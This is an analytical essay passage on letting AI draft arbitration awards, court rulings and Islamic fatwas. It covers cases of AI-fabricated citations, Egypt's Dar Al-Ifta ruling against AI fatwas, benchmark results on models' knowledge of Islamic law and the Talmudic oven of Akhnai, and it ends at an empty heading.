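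Consistency is more valuable when a rule is clear, or when drafters have rewritten a vague rule to reduce disagreement, because people can check the model's answer against the text. GPT-5's results under the choice-of-law rule would justify testing a model as a check on judges' decisions. A judge would decide first, and the software would alert her if the model's answer differed from hers. She could then check the rule to see which answer was wrong.

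Under a standard, the same warning might only mean that the model had weighed the considerations differently. A model may be more useful in such cases if it lists the possible readings instead of choosing one. Janeček and Sartor asked ChatGPT 5.2 whether a rule against vehicles in the park covers bicycles. It answered "Often yes, but not always", and explained how the answer could depend on whether the rule was meant to protect pedestrians, protect the grass or reduce noise. The warden would still have to decide what the rule was for, but she would know that the answer could depend on it.

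## Arbitration awards drafted by AI and the limit of delegation

In arbitration, a private alternative to a lawsuit, the two sides choose somebody to decide their dispute and agree beforehand to accept the decision, called an award. Since November 2025, parties to some construction disputes have been able to choose arbitration in which AI analyses the case and drafts the award, and a human arbitrator then reviews and signs it. In four other recent cases, losing parties have complained that an arbitrator or judge relied on AI improperly, but only one court ruled on the complaint.

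### What the parties can agree to

An arbitrator gets her authority from the parties, while a judge gets hers from the state and can bind a defendant without his consent. *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd and Another v Diversified Health Systems* (2002), a decision of South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal, describes consent as the hallmark of arbitration. The parties choose the arbitrator or the method of choosing one, define her powers, and can later change those powers by agreement. They can also give up protections that a court would normally provide, such as a public hearing or an appeal.

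Two building firms can therefore choose a cheap, quick award drafted by AI, but a public court that introduced the same procedure would impose it on people who never agreed to it.

This justification depends on real consent, which is easier to find between two building firms than between a company and its customers. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the American Arbitration Association, which runs the AI tool, expects to extend it eventually to consumer and employment disputes. If companies could put AI arbitration into their standard terms, many customers would accept it without noticing.

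The parties also can't decide by themselves which awards a court will enforce, and the winner needs a court's help if the loser refuses to pay. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that an award might not be enforceable in the United States if no person had signed off on it. In *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, Meliniotis (2026) asks whether English law should enforce a construction decision made entirely by AI. He argues that the obstacle is the nature of adjudication, which is a human practice of responsible judgement, rather than the current weakness of the technology.

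### How the AI arbitrator works

The association's tool, the AI Arbitrator, accepts only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents. Akin's *International Arbitration* adds that the disputes must be of low value and free of complex factual or legal issues. Mayer Brown (2025) points out that the case shouldn't depend on whether somebody is telling the truth, because there are no live witnesses. Both parties have to opt in, or the case goes to ordinary arbitration.

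The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* sets out the process.

1. Each party submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
3. The AI summarises the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues. The parties can comment, and the human arbitrator receives their comments.
4. The AI summarises the key issues for the arbitrator, who can edit them.
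5. The AI analyses those issues, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
6. The AI drafts an award.
7. The arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary, and signs and issues the award.

The parties never see the analysis in step 5 or the draft in step 6. Suppose a contract requires the owner of a block of flats to pay the builder once the building is "substantially complete". Both sides agree the flats are finished and the lift won't work for another month. The builder says people can move in, and the owner says nobody can live on the sixth floor without a lift. Each side can confirm that the AI has summarised its argument accurately. That check is useful because, as Mayer Brown notes, parties often feel that a judge or arbitrator didn't understand them. But the two sides can't check how the AI chooses between their readings, which is the only thing they disagree about.

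The human arbitrator has to make that check, and by then she has already seen the AI's analysis. Steps 4 and 5 at least let her redirect the reasoning before there is a polished draft. But the association's account doesn't require her to form her own view before she sees the analysis.

Her review matters more than a trial judge's would, because courts rarely overturn awards. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that US courts can overturn an award only if the arbitrator exceeded her powers, committed misconduct or was biased, and generally can't examine her reasoning. If she misses a bad reading of "substantially complete", it will probably stand. The association could reduce this risk by showing the parties the draft, as California judges do with tentative rulings. That would add a round of argument, but the two people with the strongest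 motives to find a mistake would see the reasoning.

The association trained the model on more than 1,500 real construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts, according to Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator*. Most mistaken readings in those awards would have gone uncorrected for the same reason, so the model may have learned some of them, though the experts may have removed others. The association's descriptions of the tool don't include how often the trained model agreed with arbitrators on cases it hadn't seen.

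### What the association reports about results

The American Arbitration Association advertises that its AI arbitrator saves 35 to 45% in cost and 20 to 25% in time. It published the time figure in October 2025, in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, and attributed it to "early testing". According to Gowling WLG, the tool covers only arbitrations that began after November 3 of that year, so the figure can't originally have come from ordinary use. The association has also said that the tool cuts a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, a reduction of 40 to 50%. It may have used different baselines for the two time figures, but it doesn't explain either figure.

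Its pages about the tool don't include the number of cases handled or how often arbitrators change the draft. The figure for changes would be most useful if it separated changes in wording from changes in who wins.

The association also offers the Resolution Simulator, which uses the same technology to give one party a non-binding prediction before it files a case, and presents it as a way to assess risk. A builder could also use it to rewrite his submissions until the simulator predicted he would win, and then opt for the AI Arbitrator. Whether this would work depends on how easily a well-written argument can change the system's decision, which the association could test.

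### The assistant who wrote the first draft

Arbitrators had help with drafting long before language models. In 1999 Peter Reynolds, a South African lawyer with about forty years' experience, arbitrated a dispute over the sale of a pharmaceutical benefits business. The parties agreed to pay for an assistant, Dario Milo, who was finishing his legal training. Milo took notes, did research, discussed the merits with Reynolds, and wrote the first draft of the award while Reynolds was in Cape Town. The sellers lost, learned about Milo's work from the itemised bill, and asked the courts to set the award aside.

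The Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa refused. It held that an arbitrator can't delegate the decision unless the parties agree, and that the question is "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". Reynolds said in an affidavit that he had told Milo his views and the result he intended before Milo started writing. He then spent 15 hours considering the draft, rewriting it and discussing it with Milo. His bill supported this, and the sellers had no evidence against it.

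The award also contained a serious mistake. Reynolds wrote that neither side relied on a particular condition in the contract, but the sellers had never conceded the point. The court thought that without this error he would presumably have rejected the buyer's reason for withholding interest it admitted owing. The court upheld the award anyway, because an honest mistake isn't misconduct. Its test therefore protects the parties' right to the judgement of the person they chose, even when that judgement is wrong. An award drafted by AI could be more accurate than one the arbitrator wrote herself and still fail the test if she simply adopted the draft.

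Milo, now a partner at the law firm Webber Wentzel, retells the story in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (2026). He thinks a South African court would set aside an award if the arbitrator had effectively left the decision to AI, but that parties who understand the arrangement can agree to give AI a more substantial role. The precedent only partly supports the American tool. The tool's users consent to a machine's draft, as the sellers consented to an assistant. But Reynolds had formed his view before the draft existed, whereas an arbitrator who follows the association's steps may form hers while reading the AI's analysis.

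### Two awards that losing parties blamed on AI

A Quebec court has since taken a stricter approach. A care provider claimed about $1.2 million from the province's health ministry, and an arbitrator ruled that the claim was too late. The provider's lawyers then found that the arbitrator, who had used AI to write his reasons, had cited legal provisions and four earlier decisions that didn't exist. The Quebec Superior Court set the award aside in 2026, according to Torkin Manes' *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*.

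The court accepted that arbitrators may use AI for research and administrative work, but held that they must write their own decisions, partly because writing helps an arbitrator reach an informed decision. An arbitrator who tries to explain why a building without a lift is substantially complete may find that she can't, and change her mind. On this view, Reynolds shouldn't have let Milo write the first draft either.

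It isn't clear that the ruling would apply to parties who had asked for an AI draft. The court relied partly on parties' freedom to choose their arbitrator, which would favour letting them choose AI drafting too. But it also relied on public confidence in arbitration, which two parties can't waive on everyone else's behalf.

*LaPaglia v. Valve* raised the same issue in the United States but didn't settle it. John LaPaglia claimed that Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, had used a monopoly to overcharge him. Steam's subscriber agreement required arbitration, which he lost. His lawyer's *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (Morrow, 2025) gave a federal court three reasons to cancel the award. The last was that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI.

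Her evidence was circumstantial. The arbitrator had issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final brief, on the day he was due to leave for the Galápagos Islands. He had mentioned using ChatGPT to write an article for an aviation club. The award included a claim that the gaming platform Roblox had succeeded with horror content, which she said had no support in the record. A law clerk had also asked ChatGPT whether AI wrote the Roblox passage, and it replied that AI probably did.

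ChatGPT's opinion is very weak evidence, since it has no record of who wrote the passage and can only guess from the style. The other facts are suspicious, but a human working in a hurry could also explain them. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Valve replied that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyer in the arbitration for submitting citations fabricated by AI. The court dismissed the case on December 9, 2025, because the amount in dispute didn't exceed the $75,000 threshold. It didn't address whether the arbitrator had used AI or was allowed to.

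### Two cases about public judges

Milo calls the concurring opinion in the Gauteng High Court's *FJL v TGO* (2026) the common-law world's leading judicial discussion of judges delegating decisions to AI. An acting judge in Johannesburg had ordered that two children stay at their private school while their father pursued an appeal. About a dozen references in his judgment were faulty. One case he cited five times didn't exist, and neither side's lawyers had supplied it.

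On July 31, 2026, three judges upheld the order. Two of them declined to discuss AI. The third, Ingrid Opperman, wrote that AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but she made no finding that the acting judge had used it. If she could have concluded that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that the acting judge had violated the father's constitutional right to a hearing before a court. That remark isn't binding because it concerns facts she didn't find. She reconsidered the order using real cases, reached the same result, and said she would forward her judgment to the body that disciplines lawyers.

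She also quoted a July 2026 ruling in which India's Supreme Court went much further. It held that a decision relying on fabricated precedents is no decision at all, whether or not the precedents affected the outcome. This rule is easy to apply because nobody has to prove what went on in the judge's mind. But it would have deprived the mother of an order that three judges thought was right, because of a mistake she didn't make.

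In *Phillips v. Parlade* (2026), a litigant in Nevada sued a state judge, alleging that the judge had let AI make her entire ruling. American judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their judicial acts, but Phillips argued that a ruling made by AI wasn't a judicial act. Federal judge Gloria Navarro rejected this argument and dismissed the suit because issuing a decision in a pending case is a normal part of a judge's job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*.

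She didn't decide whether the state judge had used AI, whether judges may delegate decisions to it, or whether the ruling was valid. Phillips could still appeal or file a disciplinary complaint. The result makes sense as a rule about lawsuits, because otherwise anyone who lost a case could sue the judge merely by alleging that a chatbot had decided it.

### Who writes the words and who forms the judgement

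These disputes involve both who decided the case and who wrote the ruling, and the answers can differ. A judge may decide a case herself and then have AI write the ruling, as the Texas federal judge Xavier Rodriguez says he sometimes does. Another may ask a chatbot who should win and then write the ruling in her own words. The second judge has delegated far more, but her ruling is less likely to contain invented citations like those that exposed the Quebec arbitrator. Such citations are good evidence that AI wrote part of a text and that nobody checked it, but weak evidence about who decided the case.

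The Quebec court is right that deciding a case and writing the reasons can't be separated completely. An arbitrator who decides first and then has AI write the reasons avoids being anchored by a draft, but she loses the chance to test her decision by writing them herself. The AI's draft doesn't replace that test, since a language model can produce fluent reasons for either side. She could recover some of the benefit by also asking for an award that reaches the opposite result and working out why she finds it less convincing.

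A California bill may force courts to distinguish drafting an award from deciding a case. An early version of SB 574 said that an arbitrator "shall not delegate any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* predicted that this would make the AI Arbitrator "virtually unusable". A court that followed the South African approach might allow the drafting if the arbitrator had made up her own mind. The AI's analysis of the key issues would be harder to defend, because parties hire an arbitrator to choose between readings of a contract. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* reports that the bill still included a ban on delegating decisions as it neared enactment. Legislators sent it to the governor in late August 2026, according to California Courts' *Use AI?* (2026), and GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) still described it as a proposed law on October 2.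 Horton warns that federal arbitration law might override a state's outright ban on AI in arbitration.

### What could prove that a person decided

Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* argues that a litigant could hardly ever prove that a machine had decided their case. Judges deliberate in confidence, South African courts presume that judges honour their oath, and the firm knows of no binding rule anywhere that requires judges to disclose their use of AI. In the school case, both sides accepted the list of errors, but Opperman still couldn't say how the errors had happened.

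Arbitration could do better, because the parties can write a duty to keep evidence into their agreement. The software could save every version of the draft, the time the arbitrator spent on each document, and a short note of her provisional view, written before she opens the AI's analysis. If the loser challenged the award, a court could inspect these records privately. They would be more informative than Reynolds's bill but not conclusive, because an arbitrator can leave a document open without reading it, or sign a draft unchanged after considering it carefully and agreeing with it.

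An award's failure to address an argument is sometimes better evidence of delegation to AI than its style. LaPaglia had also claimed that Valve sold him a defective game, and according to his petition, the award never mentioned that claim. An arbitrator who had thought through the whole case should have noticed the omission. But people also forget things when they aren't using AI, as Reynolds's mistake shows.

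Giving arbitrators opposite drafts, as with the magistrates and Tom's bicycle, would measure how much drafts influence them. The association could use files from closed cases and randomly assign each arbitrator a draft that favours the builder or one that favours the owner. Suppose 70% rule for the builder after reading a draft in his favour, and 40% do so after reading one for the owner. If nobody rules against a draft just to be contrary, 40% would side with the builder whichever draft they read, and 30% would side with the owner. The remaining 30% would adopt whichever result they were given. The experiment couldn't show whether the arbitrator in a particular case was among that 30%, but future parties could learn from it how often to expect the AI's judgement to decide an award signed by a person.

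## Fatwas and other religious rulings

A fatwa is a scholar's answer to a question about Islamic law. Unlike an arbitration award, it is usually not binding. UMK's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*, a guide from a Malaysian university, describes fatwas as influential but not legally binding. Muslims follow a fatwa because they trust the person who gave it, and those who doubt it can ask another scholar. Many Muslims now ask chatbots instead, and Egypt's official fatwa institution has forbidden them to rely on the answers. Some of its reasons concern the poor quality of the answers and would no longer apply if chatbots improved, while others concern who is entitled to answer such questions.

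### Why conflicting fatwas can all be valid

A scholar who gives fatwas is called a mufti. Sunni muftis usually work within one of four schools of law, or madhhabs: the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. Each has its own methods for deriving rules from the Quran, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did (hadith), and other sources. Shi'i Muslims have their own schools. When no established ruling covers a question, a qualified scholar can work out an answer from the sources, a practice called ijtihad.

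The Prophet once offered a funeral prayer for the Najashi, the king of Abyssinia, who had died far away. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly et al., 2025) uses this event to show how the schools of Islamic law differ. The Hanafi and Maliki schools hold that the prayer was a special privilege of the Prophet's, so Muslims today should not offer a funeral prayer for someone whose body is absent. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools hold that they may, and that anyone who calls it a privilege needs evidence. All four schools accept that the Prophet said the prayer, but they disagree about whether he set an example or made an exception.

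Sunni Muslims generally treat all four schools as valid, but that doesn't mean all four are correct. According to a hadith that Atif and colleagues cite, a jurist who makes a sincere effort is rewarded even when he gets the answer wrong. So there may be one right answer about the Najashi that two of the schools have missed. But a jurist who reasons properly has done his duty, and other people may follow him.

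Rulings also depend on who is asking. In 1903 Muslims in the Transvaal, in southern Africa, sent three questions to Egypt's Grand Mufti, Muhammad Abduh. One was whether they could wear European hats. Abduh answered that a hat didn't make anyone an unbeliever unless he wore it to show that he was leaving Islam, and that wearing one to keep off the sun or to make business easier was not objectionable. Two men wearing the same hat for different reasons could therefore receive different answers. Another question was whether Shafi'is could pray behind a Hanafi imam who left out a phrase that Shafi'is say. Abduh said they could, as long as the imam's prayer was valid in his own school.

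### What Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta forbids and allows

Abduh's successors run Dar Al-Ifta, the state institution that issues Egypt's fatwas. In 2025 somebody who often asked AI applications for religious rulings asked Dar Al-Ifta whether this was allowed. The Arabic original of the reply is dated September 22 and carries the name of the current Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad. The English version, *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, states that Islamic law doesn't permit Muslims to rely on AI applications for a fatwa.

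The fatwa starts from the principle that using AI is permissible and that each use is judged by its purpose, so the same software can be lawful for diagnosing an illness and unlawful for issuing a fatwa. It then gives three kinds of reasons against the second use.

The first is about a mufti's qualifications. He must be a Muslim who is legally accountable for his acts, honest, morally upright and able to derive rulings. According to the fatwa, nobody should rely on a person who lacks these qualities, even one learned enough to practise ijtihad.

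Another problem is that AI applications don't use a recognised method of legal reasoning to reach their answers, which may be right, wrong or contrary to established rulings.

The last is about context, since some rulings rest on local custom and have to change with it. The fatwa quotes the thirteenth-century jurist al-Qarafi, who wrote that applying such a ruling after the custom has changed goes against scholarly consensus. The fatwa concludes that "no current applications" have the flexibility of a trained human.

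Ayyad says in *Resolving Family Issues* that a machine doesn't bear a mufti's religious responsibility for the answer, and that it responds to a prompt while a scholar tries to understand the person who wrote it. Suppose a husband asks whether the divorce he pronounced during a quarrel counts. A mufti would want to know his exact words, whether he had said them before, and how his wife remembers the quarrel. The mufti might decide that the couple needs a mediator more than a ruling. Ayyad fears that the husband will read on his phone that the divorce is effective and act on it that night.

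Ayyad accepts using AI to find information but not to obtain a ruling. He says that a teenager who asks a chatbot a religious question isn't necessarily doing wrong, and that AI can help people find sources, compare scholars' opinions, translate texts and prepare questions for a qualified scholar.

According to the news site iAfrica, Dar Al-Ifta similarly ruled that Muslims may not rely independently or entirely on AI to interpret the Quran, because the software mixes sources of unequal quality and no scholar checks the result. It directed readers to established commentaries, qualified scholars and trusted institutions. The words "independently or entirely" seem to allow a reader to use a chatbot to find the right commentary and then read it.

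The institution has tried to spread this approach abroad. In *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ayyad (2025) announced a Cairo Charter for Fatwa and Artificial Intelligence at a conference with delegates from more than a hundred countries. He presented the charter as an ethical framework for muftis' use of AI, which he described as an assistant that can search legal databases, sort scholarly literature and detect extremist material online.

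Other religious bodies mostly agree. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) reports that Indonesia's Nahdlatul Ulama prohibits chatbots from issuing fatwas and that the International Islamic Fiqh Academy wants qualified scholars to vet anything AI produces on religious matters. Malaysian scholars have suggested, more practically, that an AI system should either state which school it follows or present several schools' answers.

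### The robot at the Grand Mosque

Saudi Arabia's Manara Robot, in the Grand Mosque in Mecca, answers religious questions directly in several languages and connects visitors to senior clerics by live video when a question is complex, according to iAfrica. Elmahjub and colleagues describe a Saudi fatwa robot that answers only from fatwas that scholars have already verified and passes all other questions to a live scholar.

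This is escalation, and restricting the robot to verified fatwas answers much of Ayyad's objections, because a scholar has written and taken responsibility for every ruling it can give. But the scholar wrote each ruling for somebody else, so the robot still has to match the visitor's question to one in its collection, and this can be the hard part. A pilgrim who asks whether she may skip a rite because of her health may use the same words as a woman who received a fatwa for a much more serious illness. The robot would then treat that fatwa as a match and would not call anyone.

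Escalation therefore works best for questions whose answers don't depend on the visitor, such as how many times pilgrims circle the Kaaba. For other questions, the robot would need to ask about the visitor's circumstances before choosing an answer.

### What the benchmarks measure

Three recent tests give some idea of how often language models get Islamic law wrong. Atif and colleagues asked six models to state the ruling of a named school. Elmahjub and colleagues asked nine models about 38 legal texts spanning 1,200 years and seven schools. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) gave 26 models multiple-choice questions in Arabic on the Quran, hadith and law.

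| Test | Newest models | Task | Best result on law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiqhQA (Atif and colleagues) | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Write a school's ruling | GPT-4o: 46% fully correct in English, 28% in Arabic |
| IslamicLegalBench (Elmahjub and colleagues) | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Answer questions about legal texts | GPT-5: 68% |
| IslamicMMLU (Abdelaal and colleagues) | Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 | Choose one of four answers | Gemini 3 Flash: 89% |

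Much of the rise from 46% to 89% comes from the change in test format. GPT-4o, which took both the oldest and the newest of these tests, wrote a fully correct ruling for only 28% of the Arabic questions in FiqhQA but chose the correct answer to 79% of the legal questions in IslamicMMLU. The questions were different, but recognising a ruling among four options is easier than producing it. On the multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored about ten points higher than GPT-4o. Developers have since released stronger models, which may well do better.

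FiqhQA has 120 questions, each with the four schools' answers in English and Arabic. In English, GPT-4o was fully correct on 56% of Hanafi rulings, 49% of Hanbali, 41% of Shafi'i and 37% of Maliki. Atif and colleagues suspect that it did best on Hanafi rulings because more Hanafi material is available online. In Arabic, its scores were much lower for every school and closer together, even though the researchers had taken the rulings from an Arabic encyclopedia. But its completely wrong answers rose only from 17% to 19%. Most of the change was from fully correct to partly correct, a category that could include answers with extra but relevant information.

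#### Saying "I don't know"

Atif and colleagues also tested abstention, a system's refusal to answer a question it isn't fit to decide. They told the models to say "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt, and threatened them with jail if they didn't. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 90% of a sample of Arabic questions, and nearly all the answers it gave were right. In English, it refused 20% and got about 40% wrong. GPT-4o refused no English questions and got about 45% wrong.

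A robot that referred users to a cleric whenever Gemini refused to answer would refer nine in ten Arabic speakers but very few English speakers. Gemini was more accurate in English, but its refusals depended on the language and wording of the prompt at least as much as on its accuracy. The sample had only 48 questions in each language, so the exact rates matter less than the difference between them.

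#### False premises

A person who asks a mufti about a rule may misunderstand it. To test whether models detect such mistakes, Elmahjub and colleagues wrote 51 questions that each contain one. In one question, the questioner assumes that a marriage needs four male witnesses and asks what happens if only three come. The table shows the results when the researchers also gave the models a few worked examples.

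| Model | Average score on all tasks | False premises accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 8% |
| Grok-4 | 62% | 25% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3 235B | 49% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 73% |

The paper's abstract puts six models above 40%, but its results show five. More importantly, 45 of the 51 questions misstate the author, school or century of a book, and only six misstate a legal condition. A model that gets al-Kasani's century wrong may still correctly state how many witnesses a marriage needs. The results show that weaker models tend to go along with a confident questioner, but they give little indication of how often this would produce a wrong ruling.

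The average scores should also be read with care. Each of the 13 tasks counts equally towards the average, although one has 267 questions and another has five. If every question counted equally, GPT-5 would score 77% instead of 68%. That wouldn't be a better measure, because the 267 questions are about whether a certain book discusses a certain concept, and the small Llama 3.1 8B got 98% of them right, presumably because the answer is almost always yes.

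GPT-5 explained the reason behind a rule correctly 78% of the time but listed a rule's conditions correctly only 47% of the time. Elmahjub and colleagues argue that a model can work out a plausible reason from general principles but must already know the conditions. A good explanation may persuade somebody drawing up a contract to trust a list with a condition missing. Even the strongest models refused fewer than 4% of the questions.

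#### Bias towards one school

IslamicMMLU includes 800 questions with four right answers, one from each Sunni school. The questions don't mention a school, so a model without a preference should choose each school's answer about a quarter of the time. Gemini 3 Flash came close to this, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time. After correcting for testing 26 models, Abdelaal and colleagues report that only Claude Opus 4.5 had a statistically significant preference.

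These numbers don't fit together. The test they used, chi-squared, adds up

(observed − expected)² / expected

over the four schools, and a larger total means stronger evidence of a preference. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 16.06. If GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer to 35.6% of 800 questions, it did so about 285 times when 200 would be expected. The Hanbali answers alone would contribute 85² / 200, or about 36, more than twice the total that made Claude's preference significant. Either the researchers ran the test on far fewer questions or one of the figures is wrong. Until they explain the discrepancy, nobody should conclude that the other 25 models are unbiased.

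An even score wouldn't be ideal either. A model that chose each school a quarter of the time would give a Maliki user the Maliki ruling on only one question in four, and might answer her questions about prayer from one school and those about fasting from another. A mufti would ask which school she follows or tell her that the schools differ. The models couldn't do either because they had to reply with a single letter.

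### Fourteen fatwas on yoga

All three benchmarks mainly test what the schools' books contain. *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning* (Jan, 2026) tested what living scholars have ruled about a modern practice, yoga, which is closer to what people search for. Muslim scholars disagree about yoga because of its Hindu origins. Some forbid it outright, and others allow the physical exercises without the chanting and meditation.

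In June 2025 Jan asked GPT-4o what each of 14 scholars and institutions had ruled about yoga, and compared its replies with the published fatwas. He counted six replies as right and eight as wrong, and all eight errors made the ruling more permissive. In one, GPT-4o linked to a video in which a Saudi sheikh forbids yoga but reported that he allows it. In another, it couldn't find a Zambian institution's fatwa against yoga, so it cited one about a treatment for infertility and concluded that yoga was permitted for medical conditions. For a Pakistani institution, it claimed that no fatwa existed and guessed that the institution would permit yoga.

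Jan's scoring is too harsh in places. By his own summary, Dar Al-Ifta accepts yoga as physical movement but forbids the name, and the Qatari site IslamWeb says a version without religious elements may be permissible. GPT-4o reported that both allow purely physical yoga, and he marked both replies wrong. His verdict on the reply about Malaysia's fatwa council may also be too harsh. If all three replies are counted as acceptable, GPT-4o got nine right.

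The pattern remains after this correction. By Jan's summaries, seven of the 14 fatwas forbid yoga altogether, and GPT-4o reported five of those as permitting it. It didn't report any of the other seven as a complete ban. One topic and one reply per fatwa can't establish a general bias, and Jan limits his conclusions to GPT-4o. But if the bias is real, many Muslims will not correct it by asking again, because permission is the answer they hoped for.

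The result also raises a problem for Ayyad's distinction, because comparing scholars' opinions is one of the uses he recommends. A Muslim who followed his advice in June 2025 and asked a chatbot only what scholars had said about yoga would have received a false account of several scholars' opinions. She would need to read the fatwas themselves, as a careful lawyer reads the cases that an AI assistant cites.

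### Whether better answers would be enough

Many complaints about AI fatwas concern accuracy, and newer models should reduce them. None of these tests put the same questions to muftis, so they don't show how far AI still trails muftis, or whether it does on routine questions. A fair comparison would also consider that some people who ask a chatbot have no mufti nearby and would otherwise rely on a search engine.

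The complaint that a machine doesn't know the questioner is partly about accuracy too. Ayyad himself points out that Muslims have long sought fatwas by letter, telegram and telephone. Abduh, in Cairo, ruled on the wearing of hats in the Transvaal with only a letter to go on. A mufti in that position can write back for more details or decline to answer. The models in these tests seldom declined, but developers could train a chatbot to do either. Dar Al-Ifta's phrase "no current applications" suggests that it sees this part of its argument as provisional.

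However, accuracy is not enough where several answers are valid. Suppose most Muslims ask the same two or three chatbots, and these always give one school's ruling correctly. No individual answer would be wrong, but the other schools' rulings would gradually disappear from ordinary practice without any scholar having decided that they should. Jan makes a similar point about engineers and product managers shaping religious life by accident. Listing all four schools' rulings would prevent this, though a user who needs to know what to do tonight may not find a list helpful.

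### Whether a fatwa needs a human author

One objection to AI-generated fatwas is that a fatwa needs an author who answers for it, and better models could not meet it. Dar Al-Ifta cites the jurist al-Nawawi for the saying that a mufti signs on God's behalf, which a machine has no standing to do. Even a model that scored 100% would not be a Muslim who is accountable for his acts. Knowledge was never the only requirement, since a jurist's character can disqualify him, however learned he is. Jan goes further and argues that an AI-generated fatwa has no legitimacy even when it reaches the same conclusion as a real scholar.

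One reply is that Muslims already take rules from authors they can't question. A student can look up a condition of sale in a manual by a jurist who died 900 years ago and learn the rule without any living mufti vouching for it. A model that reported the manual reliably would be a better index to the same book. Dar Al-Ifta could accept this, because reporting a ruling isn't the same as issuing one. But the difference is hard to see on a screen, because a chatbot can answer the same question with a report ("The Hanafi school allows this") or a ruling ("Yes, you may"). Designers could make the difference clearer by having the software always name the school and the book and never address the user's own case.

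A stronger reply is that the importance of accountability depends on its purpose. If it exists to make muftis careful, a machine that was demonstrably more careful would serve that purpose better, just as a camera can measure a pitch without caring about the result. If accountability is part of what makes a ruling a fatwa, evidence about accuracy is irrelevant. The hadith about the jurist's reward supports the second view, since under it the jurist's effort has value apart from the answer. Atif and colleagues note that ijtihad literally means striving to the utmost, and consider whether the engineers' effort could count. They think the comparison works only if trained scholars help design and test the system.

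On this second view, a mufti could still let AI draft a fatwa and then sign it. But he would be its accountable author only in name if he did little of the work, as with the arbitrator who signs a machine's award. The accountability objection therefore applies as much to a mufti who signs fifty AI drafts in an hour as to a chatbot. It doesn't apply to a mufti who uses software to find every ruling on a question and then makes up his own mind.

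### The oven of Akhnai

Jewish law has a famous story about an answer that is certainly right but has no authority. In tractate Bava Metzia of the Babylonian Talmud, the rabbis argue about an oven that has been cut into sections and reassembled with sand between them. Rabbi Eliezer says it can't become ritually impure, perhaps because it no longer counts as a single vessel. The other sages say it can. Eliezer offers every argument he has, and they reject them all.

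Rabbi Eliezer then turns to miracles. He says that if the law agrees with him, a carob tree will prove it, and the tree moves a hundred cubits. The sages reply that a tree proves nothing. He makes a stream run backwards and the walls of the study house lean, but the sages are still not persuaded. Finally, a voice from heaven declares that the law always follows Eliezer. Rabbi Joshua stands up and quotes Deuteronomy: "It is not in heaven." A later rabbi explains that the sages pay no attention to heavenly voices because God gave the law at Sinai, and that law tells judges to follow the majority. God is said to have laughed and replied that his children had defeated him.

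The sages' position resembles Jan's. A machine that always gave the right answer about the oven would, like the voice, be correct but not one of the people whom the law authorizes to decide. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal reasoned similarly when it upheld Reynolds's award despite his mistake.

But the story supports a ban on AI less than it first seems to, because the sages listened to Eliezer's arguments about the oven before they refused to be moved by the tree. A miracle, like a model's benchmark score, shows at most that the speaker is reliable, and on the sages' view neither should settle a case. Judges can, however, examine an argument with sources without knowing who or what produced it. A rabbi who reads a model's argument, checks the passages and finds it convincing has not obeyed a voice from heaven, though there is a separate danger that the argument may have anchored his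 judgment.

It is also doubtful whether a language model belongs on heaven's side of the comparison, since people wrote nearly everything it learned from, including a great many rabbinic opinions. The sages counted qualified people who had heard the arguments, while a model's answer reflects how much text there is on each side and how its developers trained it. This is a problem for anyone who argues that a model comes closer to reporting the majority than any single rabbi can. If Hanafi rulings are easier for a model because more of them are online, that is no reason to think that more jurists hold them.

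The two traditions also handle disagreement differently. A Shafi'i can pray behind a Hanafi while each keeps to his own school. After the vote on the oven, the sages burned the things that Eliezer had declared pure and cut him off from the community. Tractate Eruvin of the Talmud gives a gentler account of two rival schools, the houses of Hillel and Shammai. A heavenly voice declares that both speak the words of the living God, but that the law follows Hillel. Both passages still end with one rule for everyone to practise, whereas the Sunni schools leave four. An AI system that always gave the majority ruling could therefore accurately reflect how the sages decided the oven case but be a poor guide for a Maliki who wanted to know what her own school teaches.

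## Measuring how contested a rule is

Scholars have recorded the disagreements among the four Sunni schools for centuries, so Muslims can look them up. Most organisations have no such record of disagreements over their own rules. An organisation that wants software to decide only the clear cases must first identify those cases. It can't rely on the software to decline the unclear ones, because a model's refusals can depend on the language of the question. Two recent papers try to measure how contested a rule is, one by auditing content moderation at Reddit and the other by studying the rules that companies write for AI systems.

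### Why matching past decisions is a poor test

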